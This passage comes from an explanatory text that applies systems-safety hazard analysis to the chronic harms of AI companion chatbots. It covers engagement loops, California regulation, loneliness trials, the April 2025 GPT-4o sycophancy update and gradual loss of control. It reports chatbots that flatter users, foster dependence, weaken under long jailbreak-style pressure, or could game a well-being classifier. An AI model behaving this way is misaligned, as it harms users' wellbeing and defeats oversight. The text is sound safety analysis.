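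| Wrong duration | Frequency | The chatbot continues a conversation when the day's total would take the user's exposure above *X* [H-1]. | It must bring the conversation to a close before exposure passes *X*. |

A reviewer would probably approve any one of these messages. "Come and tell me how it went tomorrow" is a kind message to send someone before a job interview. It becomes a problem when the chatbot ends every conversation that way for three months.

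**Step 4.** The team works out how these actions could come about and what would prevent them.

In one scenario, the operator rewards the chatbot during training whenever users return the next day, so training favours replies that give users a reason to come back. The operator takes the man's daily use and high ratings as signs that he is doing well. In the fourth month his old friends stop calling, but the operator's data doesn't show this. The operator must not reward return visits unless it also checks how users are doing. Chalkidis and Søgaard go further and propose a policy of encouraging users to disengage, though they see no obvious financial reason for companies to adopt it.

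In another scenario, the chatbot keeps a memory of past conversations. In the first week the man writes that his sister doesn't care about him. They make up a month later, but he doesn't mention it, and the chatbot continues to advise him as if they were estranged. Li and colleagues point out that a mistaken assumption can persist this way. The chatbot must check an old judgement about someone before relying on it.

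The operator can also count every hour correctly and still underestimate the man's exposure because he uses a second companion app, which goes uncounted like the unreported pen injection. His phone's operating system could add up the time across both apps, so the team would need to include it in the control structure.

The time limit could cause the acute hazard if the man reaches it just after writing that he wants to die and the chatbot closes the conversation. As with insulin, a measure that reduces chronic harm would then make an acute harm more likely. The chatbot must therefore connect him with help before any limit takes effect.

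Nobody knows the right values for *X*, *A*, *B* or *C*, how quickly people recover from this kind of exposure, or whether an hour of comfort and an hour of flirting should count equally. The recovery rate alone could reverse the conclusion, as it did in the accumulation model. Researchers would have to follow chatbot users for months to narrow down these unknowns.

The team can act on much of the analysis without knowing any of these numbers. It can stop rewarding return visits, survey its users and make the time limit safe in a crisis, but it can't claim that a particular number of hours is safe.

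### When use leads to more use

The man's exposure was the same every day, but in practice a lonely person may use a companion chatbot more, and using it more may leave him lonelier. Analysts can draw this as a causal loop diagram. An arrow with a plus sign means that two quantities change in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they change in opposite directions:

- More time with the chatbot leaves less time with friends (minus).
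- Less time with friends means more loneliness (minus).
- More loneliness means more time with the chatbot (plus).

A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, so it amplifies a change in any of its quantities. A loop with an odd number is balancing and counteracts the change, as when a user gets bored with the chatbot and goes out.

STAMP is a theory of feedback, so the two approaches fit together well. A control structure shows who can influence a process, and the loops show how that process changes over time. Zanon Brenck combined them in her Instagram analysis.

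A causal loop diagram has no numbers and can't show whether a loop takes a week or ten years to cause harm. For that, analysts can build a system dynamics model, in which they write equations for the quantities that accumulate and the rates at which they rise and fall, then simulate the result. The accumulation model is a very small example. To add a reinforcing loop, suppose each day's exposure is half a unit plus 5 per cent of the previous day's level:

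$$x_t = 0.5 + 0.05\,L_{t-1}$$

Substituting this into the original equation gives

$$L_t = 0.95\,L_{t-1} + 0.5$$

With the loop, the level approaches 10, whereas without it the level would never reach 5. The level passes 8 on day 32, when daily exposure has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 units. The loop affects the level in the same way as slower recovery. If the loop were twice as strong, the level would rise by half a unit every day indefinitely. A small change that weakens the loop, such as dropping the invitations to return, could therefore do more good than its effect on any one day would suggest.

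A larger example comes from NASA, which set up an independent group of engineers with authority over technical requirements after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority*, modelled the group's control structure and used system dynamics to simulate how it might develop. In some simulations the group stayed effective, but in others its influence grew quickly and then collapsed, and risk rose again. The control structure could look the same on the first day in both cases, so analysts couldn't have distinguished them using the diagram alone. However, modellers have to estimate many of the equations the simulations depend on, such as those for influence and workload.

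### California's crisis protocol and break reminders

California lawmakers have tried to control both acute and chronic harm from companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a company from operating one without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, whatever the user's age. The company must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. This referral is a safeguard against acute harm, because a single message triggers it and a tester can check it in one conversation.

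SB 243 also requires break reminders, but only for users the company knows are minors. They must receive one at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions, along with a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, would have required companies to remind every user that the chatbot wasn't human.

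The reminder responds to exposure, but only within one sitting. The law doesn't define "continuing". If a long break restarts the clock, the reminder has the same weakness as a limit on each TikTok session, and a child who chats for 2 hours 50 minutes every morning and every evening will never see one. A child who does see a reminder can dismiss it and keep chatting.

From July 2027, companies must send the state yearly reports on their crisis protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made. The law doesn't allow the reports to include anything else, so state officials will have feedback about acute harm but none about how long or how often people use these products.

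On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which will soon change the rules for minors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents sued its developer, OpenAI. The official summary, published in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), shows that the new law deletes SB 243's requirements for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The crisis protocol for all users remains in place.

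National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the replacement, which by default limits a child's companion chatbot use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements don't apply until 1 July. If the old reminder lapses in January, children could have neither the reminder nor the limits for six months.

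| Measure | Who it covers | What triggers it | Exposure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol (SB 243) | All users | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | All of it |
| Break reminder (SB 243) | Known minors | Three hours of continuing use | Any number of shorter sessions |
| Session limit (SB 1119) | Children, by default | One hour of continuous use | Repeated sessions |
| Daily limit (SB 1119) | Children, by default | Two hours in a day | Use on many days in a row |

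The daily limit comes closest to controlling accumulated exposure. At two hours a day it allows up to 730 hours a year, but in the accumulation model any daily limit also caps the level. If 90 per cent of the level remains each day, two hours a day cannot raise it above 20. If the hazardous level were 8, the daily limit would have to be 48 minutes. A daily limit is simple to enforce because the software needs only that day's total, but it would stop a child from having one three-hour conversation a week, even though that pattern is safe in the model.

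Other parts of SB 1119 could weaken the loop in which use leads to more use. The default settings turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

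Lawmakers also changed how the bill dealt with flattery. A June 2026 draft, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have covered responses that validate users' wishes in order to increase engagement, if they were likely to substantially impair users' autonomy or decision-making. The final law covers praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. This rule is easier to enforce because a tester can check compliance by reading one conversation, without evidence about the effect on users. But a chatbot could still comply while giving a child mild, plausible praise every day for a year.

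## Measuring chronic harm in people who use AI

Controlling a chronic hazard requires measuring people's exposure and its effects. Diabetes doctors can do this with the HbA1c test. Researchers who study AI users mostly have short trials, surveys, usage records and simulated conversations. Few of these methods can show that the AI caused a harm, and some give no result until months after the exposure began.

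### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

A randomised trial is the most convincing way to show that one thing causes another. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Several teams have used such trials to test whether chatbots affect loneliness, which they measure with questionnaires.

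Early results on loneliness favoured chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues asked people to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes. A friendly, empathetic version reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A helpful but unempathetic version had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. People who talked to a human-like chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely. The paper limits its claim to "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week, as quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review.

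Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester. Each day, one group texted another new student, a second chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) puts the reduction at about 9 per cent for those students and 2 per cent for those who used the chatbot or the journal.

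*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks. This result is hard to interpret, because someone may want company more after good practice at talking or after too little human contact.

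The largest trial so far comes from France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, half of them in the chatbot group (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). The chatbot group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

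The French participants grew lonelier even though they rated their AI conversations as enjoyable. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings would have missed the increase in loneliness.

The French result has so far appeared only in a working paper. The participants were also following an instruction, so people who seek out a chatbot themselves may react differently. The trial was large enough that, by the standard calculation, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. An effect that small would be hard to notice in any one person.

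### A null result from MIT and OpenAI

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a four-week trial with 981 people, jointly run by MIT and OpenAI, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They varied how people communicated with ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and what they talked about (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked). The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

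Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so this result doesn't show that chatbots leave loneliness unchanged. If all nine combinations had increased loneliness equally, Fang and colleagues would have seen no difference between them. Use was also fairly light, at about 11 messages per person per day. With roughly 327 people on each mode of communication, the trial would often have missed a difference smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation.

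The five trials disagree partly because they compared chatbots with different things.

| Trial | Length | What the chatbot group was compared with | Loneliness in the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Up to one week | Several conditions, including talking to a person | Lower, at about the same level as after talking to a person |
| UBC | Two weeks | Texting a student; writing in a journal | No better than with the journal |
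| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks | Life as usual | Higher |

If chatbots make people lonely mainly by replacing evenings with friends, a trial that compares them with word games could miss the effect, because word games take up time too. A comparison with ordinary life would include it. The timing of the questionnaire also matters, because a conversation could comfort someone that evening and still contribute to loneliness over the month.

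Results are harder to interpret when a study has no comparison group. Osmonbekov also describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That is encouraging, but the UBC students who only wrote a sentence a day also became about 2 per cent less lonely. If the UBC trial had included only the chatbot group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the same 2 per cent.

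### Heavy users and misleading averages

Surveys can follow people for longer than trials of a few weeks can. In a study in *Psychological Science*, researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who reported using chatbots more tended to be lonelier, according to 404 Media. Hedrih (2026) reports that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, which may in turn make them lonelier.

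Repeated surveys help with this problem by letting researchers check which change came first, but they can't rule out a third cause. Someone who loses a job in March may use a chatbot more in June and feel lonelier in September, even if the chatbot didn't contribute to the loneliness.

OpenAI and MIT also studied existing ChatGPT users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotional content, and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people used ChatGPT for fairly neutral purposes, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In both this study and the trial, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with other people.

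An average can hide harm to a small group of users. In a hypothetical example, 950 out of 1,000 users become one point less lonely on a questionnaire and the other 50 become ten points lonelier. The average improves by 0.45 points, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that its product helps.

A comparison between heavy and light users is observational even inside a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text, but the participants decided how long to talk, and those who were already becoming lonely may have talked for longer. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining the groups before the trial starts, using something they have already measured, such as each person's loneliness.

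The same difficulty affects a more favourable finding from the trial. After adjusting for time spent, Phang and colleagues report that people who used voice had better emotional well-being than those who used text. But participants chose how much time to spend, so the adjustment brings back the differences between people that random assignment was supposed to remove.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Phang and colleagues' study as an indication that talking to chatbots can increase loneliness. The French trial is better evidence because researchers randomly chose which participants to ask to talk to a chatbot.

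### Willingness to repair a quarrel

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users too much. Ifländer and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who interacted with sycophantic systems became more convinced that they were right and less willing to mend conflicts with others.

Willingness to make up after a quarrel matters for chronic harm because a friendship can survive one unrepaired quarrel more easily than ten. But willingness is only an intention, so to measure the harm to friendships, researchers would have to find out months later whether the people had made up, preferably by asking both of them. Mitchell and colleagues mention a three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues examined how sycophantic AI affects people's views of their relationships. That is closer to the timescale of the harm, though still short for a friendship.

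### Skills that people stop using

Researchers can measure loss of skill more directly than loneliness by taking the AI away and seeing how well people perform. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did roughly this with endoscopists in Poland who had been using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths less often after their centres introduced AI than before.

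The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload over the same period could account for some of the decline. But it measured how well doctors work when the AI isn't available, which a hospital needs to know.

A hospital would struggle to detect such a decline in a single doctor. Suppose a doctor finds a growth in 30 per cent of examinations and the rate falls to 25 per cent. By the standard calculation, the hospital would need about 1,250 examinations before the change and as many after it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. It could pool the results of many doctors, but the average might hide the few whose detection rates had fallen the most.

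Dose calculation is easier to test because the hospital can give every doctor the same problems. Differences between patients don't affect the scores, and the difficulty can stay the same each year. The hospital has to run the first test before doctors start using the prescribing assistant, because it can't measure that baseline later. A junior doctor who has always used the assistant has no baseline score. The hospital would have to compare that doctor with doctors who trained without the assistant, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

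### Simulated users

Developers want to find dangerous behaviour before they release a system and expose real users to it, so some researchers have a language model play the user.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to serious harm. They chose three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, the language model GPT-5 wrote five variations for each of 24 groups of users, defined by age, gender and income. This gave

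$$18 \times 24 \times 5 = 2{,}160$$

scenarios. In one, a teenager complains about limits on device use. The chatbot in the scenario takes the teenager's side against the family, and the conversation escalates towards violence.

For each scenario, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues generated messages from a user whose condition worsens over three to five stages, following clinical models of how such conditions develop. They ran the conversations with four language models. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then rated each reply by whether it made further harm more or less likely. It rated 53 per cent of the replies helpful, 10 per cent neutral and 37 per cent harmful.

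The simulation is good for finding replies that a developer should fix. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sorted the harmful replies into 15 patterns, which an analyst could use to look for loss scenarios in step 4 of STPA. But the 37 per cent doesn't measure how often people are harmed. The simulated user's decline is built into the messages, so the study can't show whether a good reply would have helped or a bad one made things worse.

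The rating method also limits what the study can show about chronic harm. GPT-5-mini rated one exchange at a time, with a description of the scenario but without the earlier conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose this design to keep each rating independent, but the model can miss harm that accumulates, just as analysts can when they check commands one at a time.

GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios and was one of the four models tested, and a smaller model from the same family did the rating. Any flaw the two models share could affect every stage. For example, the four models did worse with elderly users, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated users can reflect stereotypes in a model's training data. The result may partly depend on how GPT-5 portrays elderly people.

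In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user who kept pressing for dangerous medical or weapons information, while another copy played the assistant. An automated classifier rated 85 to 100 per cent of the assistant's first replies as safe. After about 50 replies, the rate had fallen to between 15 and 44 per cent.

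The decline continued even when the classifier rated the user's messages as less harmful. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions may influence its later answers, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They tested three models that anyone can download, with two initial requests and one classifier, and they don't claim to know how common the problem is.

These results are a good reason to test more than the model's first reply. They reveal less about chronic harm, because a persistent user could obtain dangerous instructions in a single evening and the resulting harm would probably be acute. The experiment measured how the model's behaviour weakened but did not measure changes in people.

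A simulated user has no friendships or skills that using AI could erode. Developers can make one write that it feels lonely, but that text is a model's prediction of what such a person would write. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulated conversations become less realistic as they get longer, and that they can't reveal kinds of harm that are missing from the model's training data. Some chronic harms from a new technology are likely to be missing from that data.

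### What longer studies would need

The longest trial that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted 12 weeks, and most lasted three or four. Whether four weeks is long enough depends on how quickly people recover. In the accumulation model from the previous section, a person steadily exposed for 28 days reaches 95 per cent of their eventual level if 90 per cent of the level remains from one day to the next, but only 25 per cent if 99 per cent remains. Researchers who found a small effect after a month wouldn't know whether it was close to its eventual size or only a quarter of it.

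Longer trials lose more participants. If 3 per cent of those remaining dropped out each week, a trial would have 89 per cent of its participants after four weeks but only 21 per cent after a year. The result would also be misleading if people becoming isolated were the most likely to stop answering. Over a year, many people in the comparison group would probably start using chatbots, and the chatbot's developer might replace the model halfway through.

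People may also talk differently when they know researchers are recording them. Studies of ordinary use avoid some of these problems but can't establish cause by themselves. Companies own most of this data, though some researchers now ask users to donate their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking participants for consent more than once, because people may later reveal things they didn't expect to share when they signed up.

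The data have to include dates, because a count of messages is a poor measure of exposure. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, a user who mentions mental health problems ten times in one conversation may just be curious, but mentioning them once a week for ten weeks could indicate a more serious problem. A person's goals can also change over months, so a researcher shouldn't assume that a habit is harmful just because it differs from what the person wanted at the start.

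Questionnaires also need checking. Psychologists have tested many on large populations, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this work has a Western bias. Some researchers try to replace questionnaires with models that estimate a person's mental state from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates weak and specific to their context, and point out that people may have a problem without mentioning it.

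### Feedback that companies and hospitals could use now

Several of these measurements could already go into a control structure, although most would be useful only in combination.

| Measurement | What it detects | Delay | Whether it can show cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Exposure to one product | Up to a day | No |
| Automated classifiers | Signs of loneliness or dependence in what users write | Up to a day | No |
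| User ratings | Enjoyment | None | No |
| Repeated surveys | Loneliness and contact with others | Weeks or months | Only with random assignment |
| Tests without the AI | Loss of skill | Months | Only with a suitable comparison group |
| Simulated users | Dangerous replies | None; available before release | Not for harm to people |

Usage records and classifiers give results quickly enough for a chatbot's operator to use in daily decisions. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers without anyone reading the conversations, which protects privacy. They found that the results agreed with users' survey answers, but they don't consider the classifiers precise enough to judge individual conversations.

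One version of the classifiers is more likely to wrongly flag long conversations, because it flags the whole conversation if any message triggers it. If it wrongly flagged 1 message in 100, independently, it would wrongly flag about 10 per cent of conversations with ten messages and 63 per cent of those with 100. Heavy users would then look more troubled simply because they write more. Phang and colleagues adjusted for this in a separate analysis, and any operator that used the classifiers to trigger a safeguard would also need to adjust for it.

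Survey results arrive later, but they could show whether a feature causes harm if the operator assigned users to groups at random. For example, the operator could turn off invitations to return for a random half of its consenting users, then ask both halves about their friendships three months later. Companies already run experiments like this to see which features people use most. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, lists questions for AI companies, including whether they have tested how sycophancy affects engagement and whether longer memory makes a model more sycophantic. Regulators and other outsiders can use such results as feedback only if companies share them.

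Mitchell and colleagues would also use measurements of users' well-being to train models. This could help, but it could also make the measurements unreliable. If developers rewarded a chatbot whenever the classifier found fewer signs of loneliness, the chatbot might learn to change the subject when a user mentioned being alone. The classifier's score would improve while the user remained just as lonely. The operator would need another measure, such as a survey, that played no part in training.

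Some losses still have no usable feedback. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that damage to thinking and mental health is hard to identify early and that detecting it may require following a person across many conversations. A gradual change in what someone values or notices is even harder to detect, because there is rarely a record of what they were like before. The same is true of a skill that a person never acquired but would have without the AI.

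These measurements also don't cover harm to a user's friends and family. Researchers could ask users for permission to survey a friend or relative, but they would miss people the user has already lost touch with.

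## How safeguards weaken after deployment

A hazard analysis describes a system as its designers expect people to run it. After release, staff find quicker ways to work, managers cut costs and customers find new uses. Each change may be sensible, but together they can make the safeguards much weaker than those the team analysed. As with the corroded tank, the weakening can take years and still end in an acute accident.

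### Drift under cost and workload pressure

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives the best-known account of this process. Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, starts from the fact that instructions never settle every detail of a job, so workers have to decide some things themselves. In practice they almost never follow the rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can hold a kind of strike by following every rule exactly.

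Workers can choose how to do their work within three limits. The business fails if the work costs too much, the staff can't cope if it takes too much effort, and beyond the third limit the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People try small variations every day and keep the ones that save time or money.

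Workers may get no warning as they approach the limit of safe operation, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection. If a pharmacist skips a check and the dose happens to be right, nothing goes wrong. Whether skipping the check is safe also depends on what the doctors and nurses are skipping, which the pharmacist can't see.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, lorries carried excess loads and the ship took too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Managers had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew, working under time pressure, changed how they docked because the berth was different. The decision-makers were trying to save money in their own parts of the business, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

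Rasmussen concludes that preventing the final mistake in such a case would probably only delay the accident until something else triggered it. But he worked backwards from disasters, so his examples can't show how often organisations drift towards the limit and then recover.

He doubts two common remedies. If engineers add a wider safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He prefers to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. This could mean telling the pharmacists how many planted errors they missed last month.

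### Parts that change out of step

Safeguards can also weaken when one part of a system changes and another part that depends on it does not. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) uses the example of TCAS, a device on most commercial aircraft that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend.

The designers of TCAS assumed that traffic density would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, until roughly 2010. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure. If traffic exceeded that density, TCAS would still work as built, but engineers would have to redo the calculations. Drones could also violate the assumption that nearby aircraft won't make abrupt manoeuvres.

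In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The designers' rule was that pilots should always follow TCAS. They relied on airlines to teach it, but one airline had long failed to do so, and apparently nobody was checking. Two controllers should also have been on duty, but the control centre had been using only one at night. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's audible collision alert, and he didn't know. Somebody could have noticed from any of these changes that the safeguards were failing.

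### Updates, new uses and trusting checkers

AI products are especially prone to this kind of mismatch because developers can change a model's behaviour for every user within a day or two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update can also give a model abilities that its safeguards don't cover, as with the image tool that became able to forge letters.

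The way people use a model can change even if the model doesn't. OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Such advice had not been a main focus of its safety work.

People who check an automated system come to rely on it. In 2016, a Tesla driver died when his car, running on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. As Dobbe recounts, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged, but US accident investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

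Improving the model can make this problem worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital's prescribing assistant gets 1 dose in 1,000 wrong and pharmacists catch 95 per cent of the errors. Patients therefore receive 1 wrong dose in every 20,000. A new version gets only 1 dose in 5,000 wrong, but the pharmacists now see errors so rarely that they check less carefully and catch only half. Patients then receive 1 wrong dose in every 10,000, twice the rate under the old version.

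### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

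The control structure below follows OpenAI's account. OpenAI describes nearly every decision as something "we" did, so the separate roles are an interpretation.

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Launch decision-makers | ChatGPT | Commands: release, withhold or withdraw an update |
| Training team | Model | Commands: reward signals and how much each counts |
| Model | Users | Replies |
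| Users | Training team | Feedback: thumbs up or down |
| Users in a small trial | Launch decision-makers | Feedback: ratings, preferred answers, patterns of use |
| Automated tests | Launch decision-makers | Feedback: scores for ability and behaviour |
| Expert testers | Launch decision-makers | Feedback: the model "felt" slightly off |
| Automated tests | Launch decision-makers | Missing feedback: a score for sycophancy |
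| Users | Launch decision-makers | Missing feedback: how the replies affect people over time |

The new version generally did well in automated tests, and the people in the small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions on topics such as suicide and health. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI hadn't specifically asked its expert testers to look for it. OpenAI researchers were also working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

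The test results were good but a few testers were uneasy, and the decision-makers chose to release the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was releasing an update that made the model encourage users' anger and impulsive decisions. The decision-makers' process model was wrong because they took users' approval as evidence that the update was an improvement. OpenAI had just trained the model to win users' approval, so a trial that measured approval was a poor check on the new reward.

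OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly because the model's flattery was obvious. A milder change that users enjoyed might have gone unnoticed for months, and would have been more likely to cause chronic harm.

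The case only partly fits Rasmussen's account, because there was one identifiable bad decision. But people's use of ChatGPT had changed faster than OpenAI's tests, so the decision-makers had only a vague warning to weigh against the good results. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when other results look good. It published no test scores or estimate of how many people the update harmed, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was for or against releasing it.

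### Leading indicators

Leveson proposes countering drift by monitoring the assumptions behind the safety analysis. A leading indicator is a measurement that shows, before any loss, that one of these assumptions no longer holds. Choosing measurements this way is more selective than collecting as much data as possible. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the space shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and Leveson says none of them helped predict the accident.

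A team can set up its indicators in five steps:

1. **List the assumptions.** The STPA results supply many of them, since each constraint assumes that somebody enforces it and each safeguard assumes that it works. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) distinguish assumptions that were wrong from the start from those that became wrong later.
2. **Decide how each could fail.** Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime and doesn't ask for a probability. She warns that people find it easier to imagine a dramatic event than a slow change.
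3. **Protect the assumption, and prepare for its failure.** Designers can make a check hard to skip, for example, and also plan what to do if people skip it anyway. For changes they already expect, such as a new model version, they can decide in advance to repeat the analysis.
4. **Assign a check, an owner and an action.** The team writes down how and when somebody will check the assumption, who that is, and what happens if it has failed.
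5. **Review the list.** If an accident happens without warning, the team finds out which indicator was missing, or why nobody acted on it.

Even assumptions that seem secure need checking. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that they had wrongly assumed some evaluations were isolated from real systems.

The choice of owner matters because people under pressure can find reasons to dismiss a warning. At Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, staff turned off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical, probably to save money, and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. An audit two years before the 1984 disaster had found most of the practices that led directly to it, but nobody corrected them. Leveson therefore wants the team to write the response before a warning arrives, and suggests giving the job to people who aren't responsible for the project's costs and deadlines.

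The evidence for the method is limited. Dokas and colleagues tried a related version at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the plant wasn't already using. Its managers adopted 14. The trial shows that the method can find warning signs that experienced staff consider useful, but not that it prevents accidents.

Leveson's approach also requires some judgment of likelihood. She would consider any assumption that could possibly fail, unless its failure is as implausible as a meteorite hitting an aircraft. A team with hundreds of assumptions will have to decide many cases that are less clear.

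### Three assumptions about a prescribing assistant

Here is how the hospital might apply the method to its assistant. The entries are invented.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Check | Owner | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists catch 90 per cent of wrong doses. | They rarely see an error and stop looking carefully. | Plant 20 wrong doses a month and count how many they catch. | Patient-safety officer | Have a second pharmacist calculate doses of high-risk drugs. |
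| The current version is as safe as the one the hospital tested. | The supplier updates the model. | Run the same set of test cases before every update, and weekly in case an update arrives unannounced. | Clinical software manager | Go back to the old version, or switch the assistant off. |
| Doctors use the assistant only for adults. | The children's ward tries it to save time. | Count requests by patient age every week. | Head of children's medicine | Block requests for children until the team has repeated the analysis. |

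For the first check, the hospital has to decide how many missed errors should trigger action. Suppose it acts when pharmacists miss five or more of the 20 planted errors. If they still catch 90 per cent on average, and each planted error is an independent test, they will miss that many by chance in about 4 per cent of months. If their average has fallen to 60 per cent, they will do so in about 95 per cent of months. Twenty planted errors can therefore reveal a large decline quickly, but a fall from 90 to 85 per cent could go unnoticed for a long time.

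The check also creates a hazard, because a pharmacist may miss a planted error. The software must remove every planted dose before it can reach a patient.

The patient-safety officer is a better owner than the pharmacy manager, who may be under pressure to get prescriptions out faster. The software manager can switch the assistant off only if the hospital can manage without it, which is also an assumption.

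### Gradual loss of control

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when that kind of assumption fails. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Some researchers worry about a sudden loss, but it can also happen passively, as people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight.

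Barrett and colleagues go through the parts of a control loop and list plausible ways each could contribute to weakening safeguards. They consider only a simple loop in which people oversee a system that contains AI, and their worked example is hypothetical. They give no evidence of how common these causes are.

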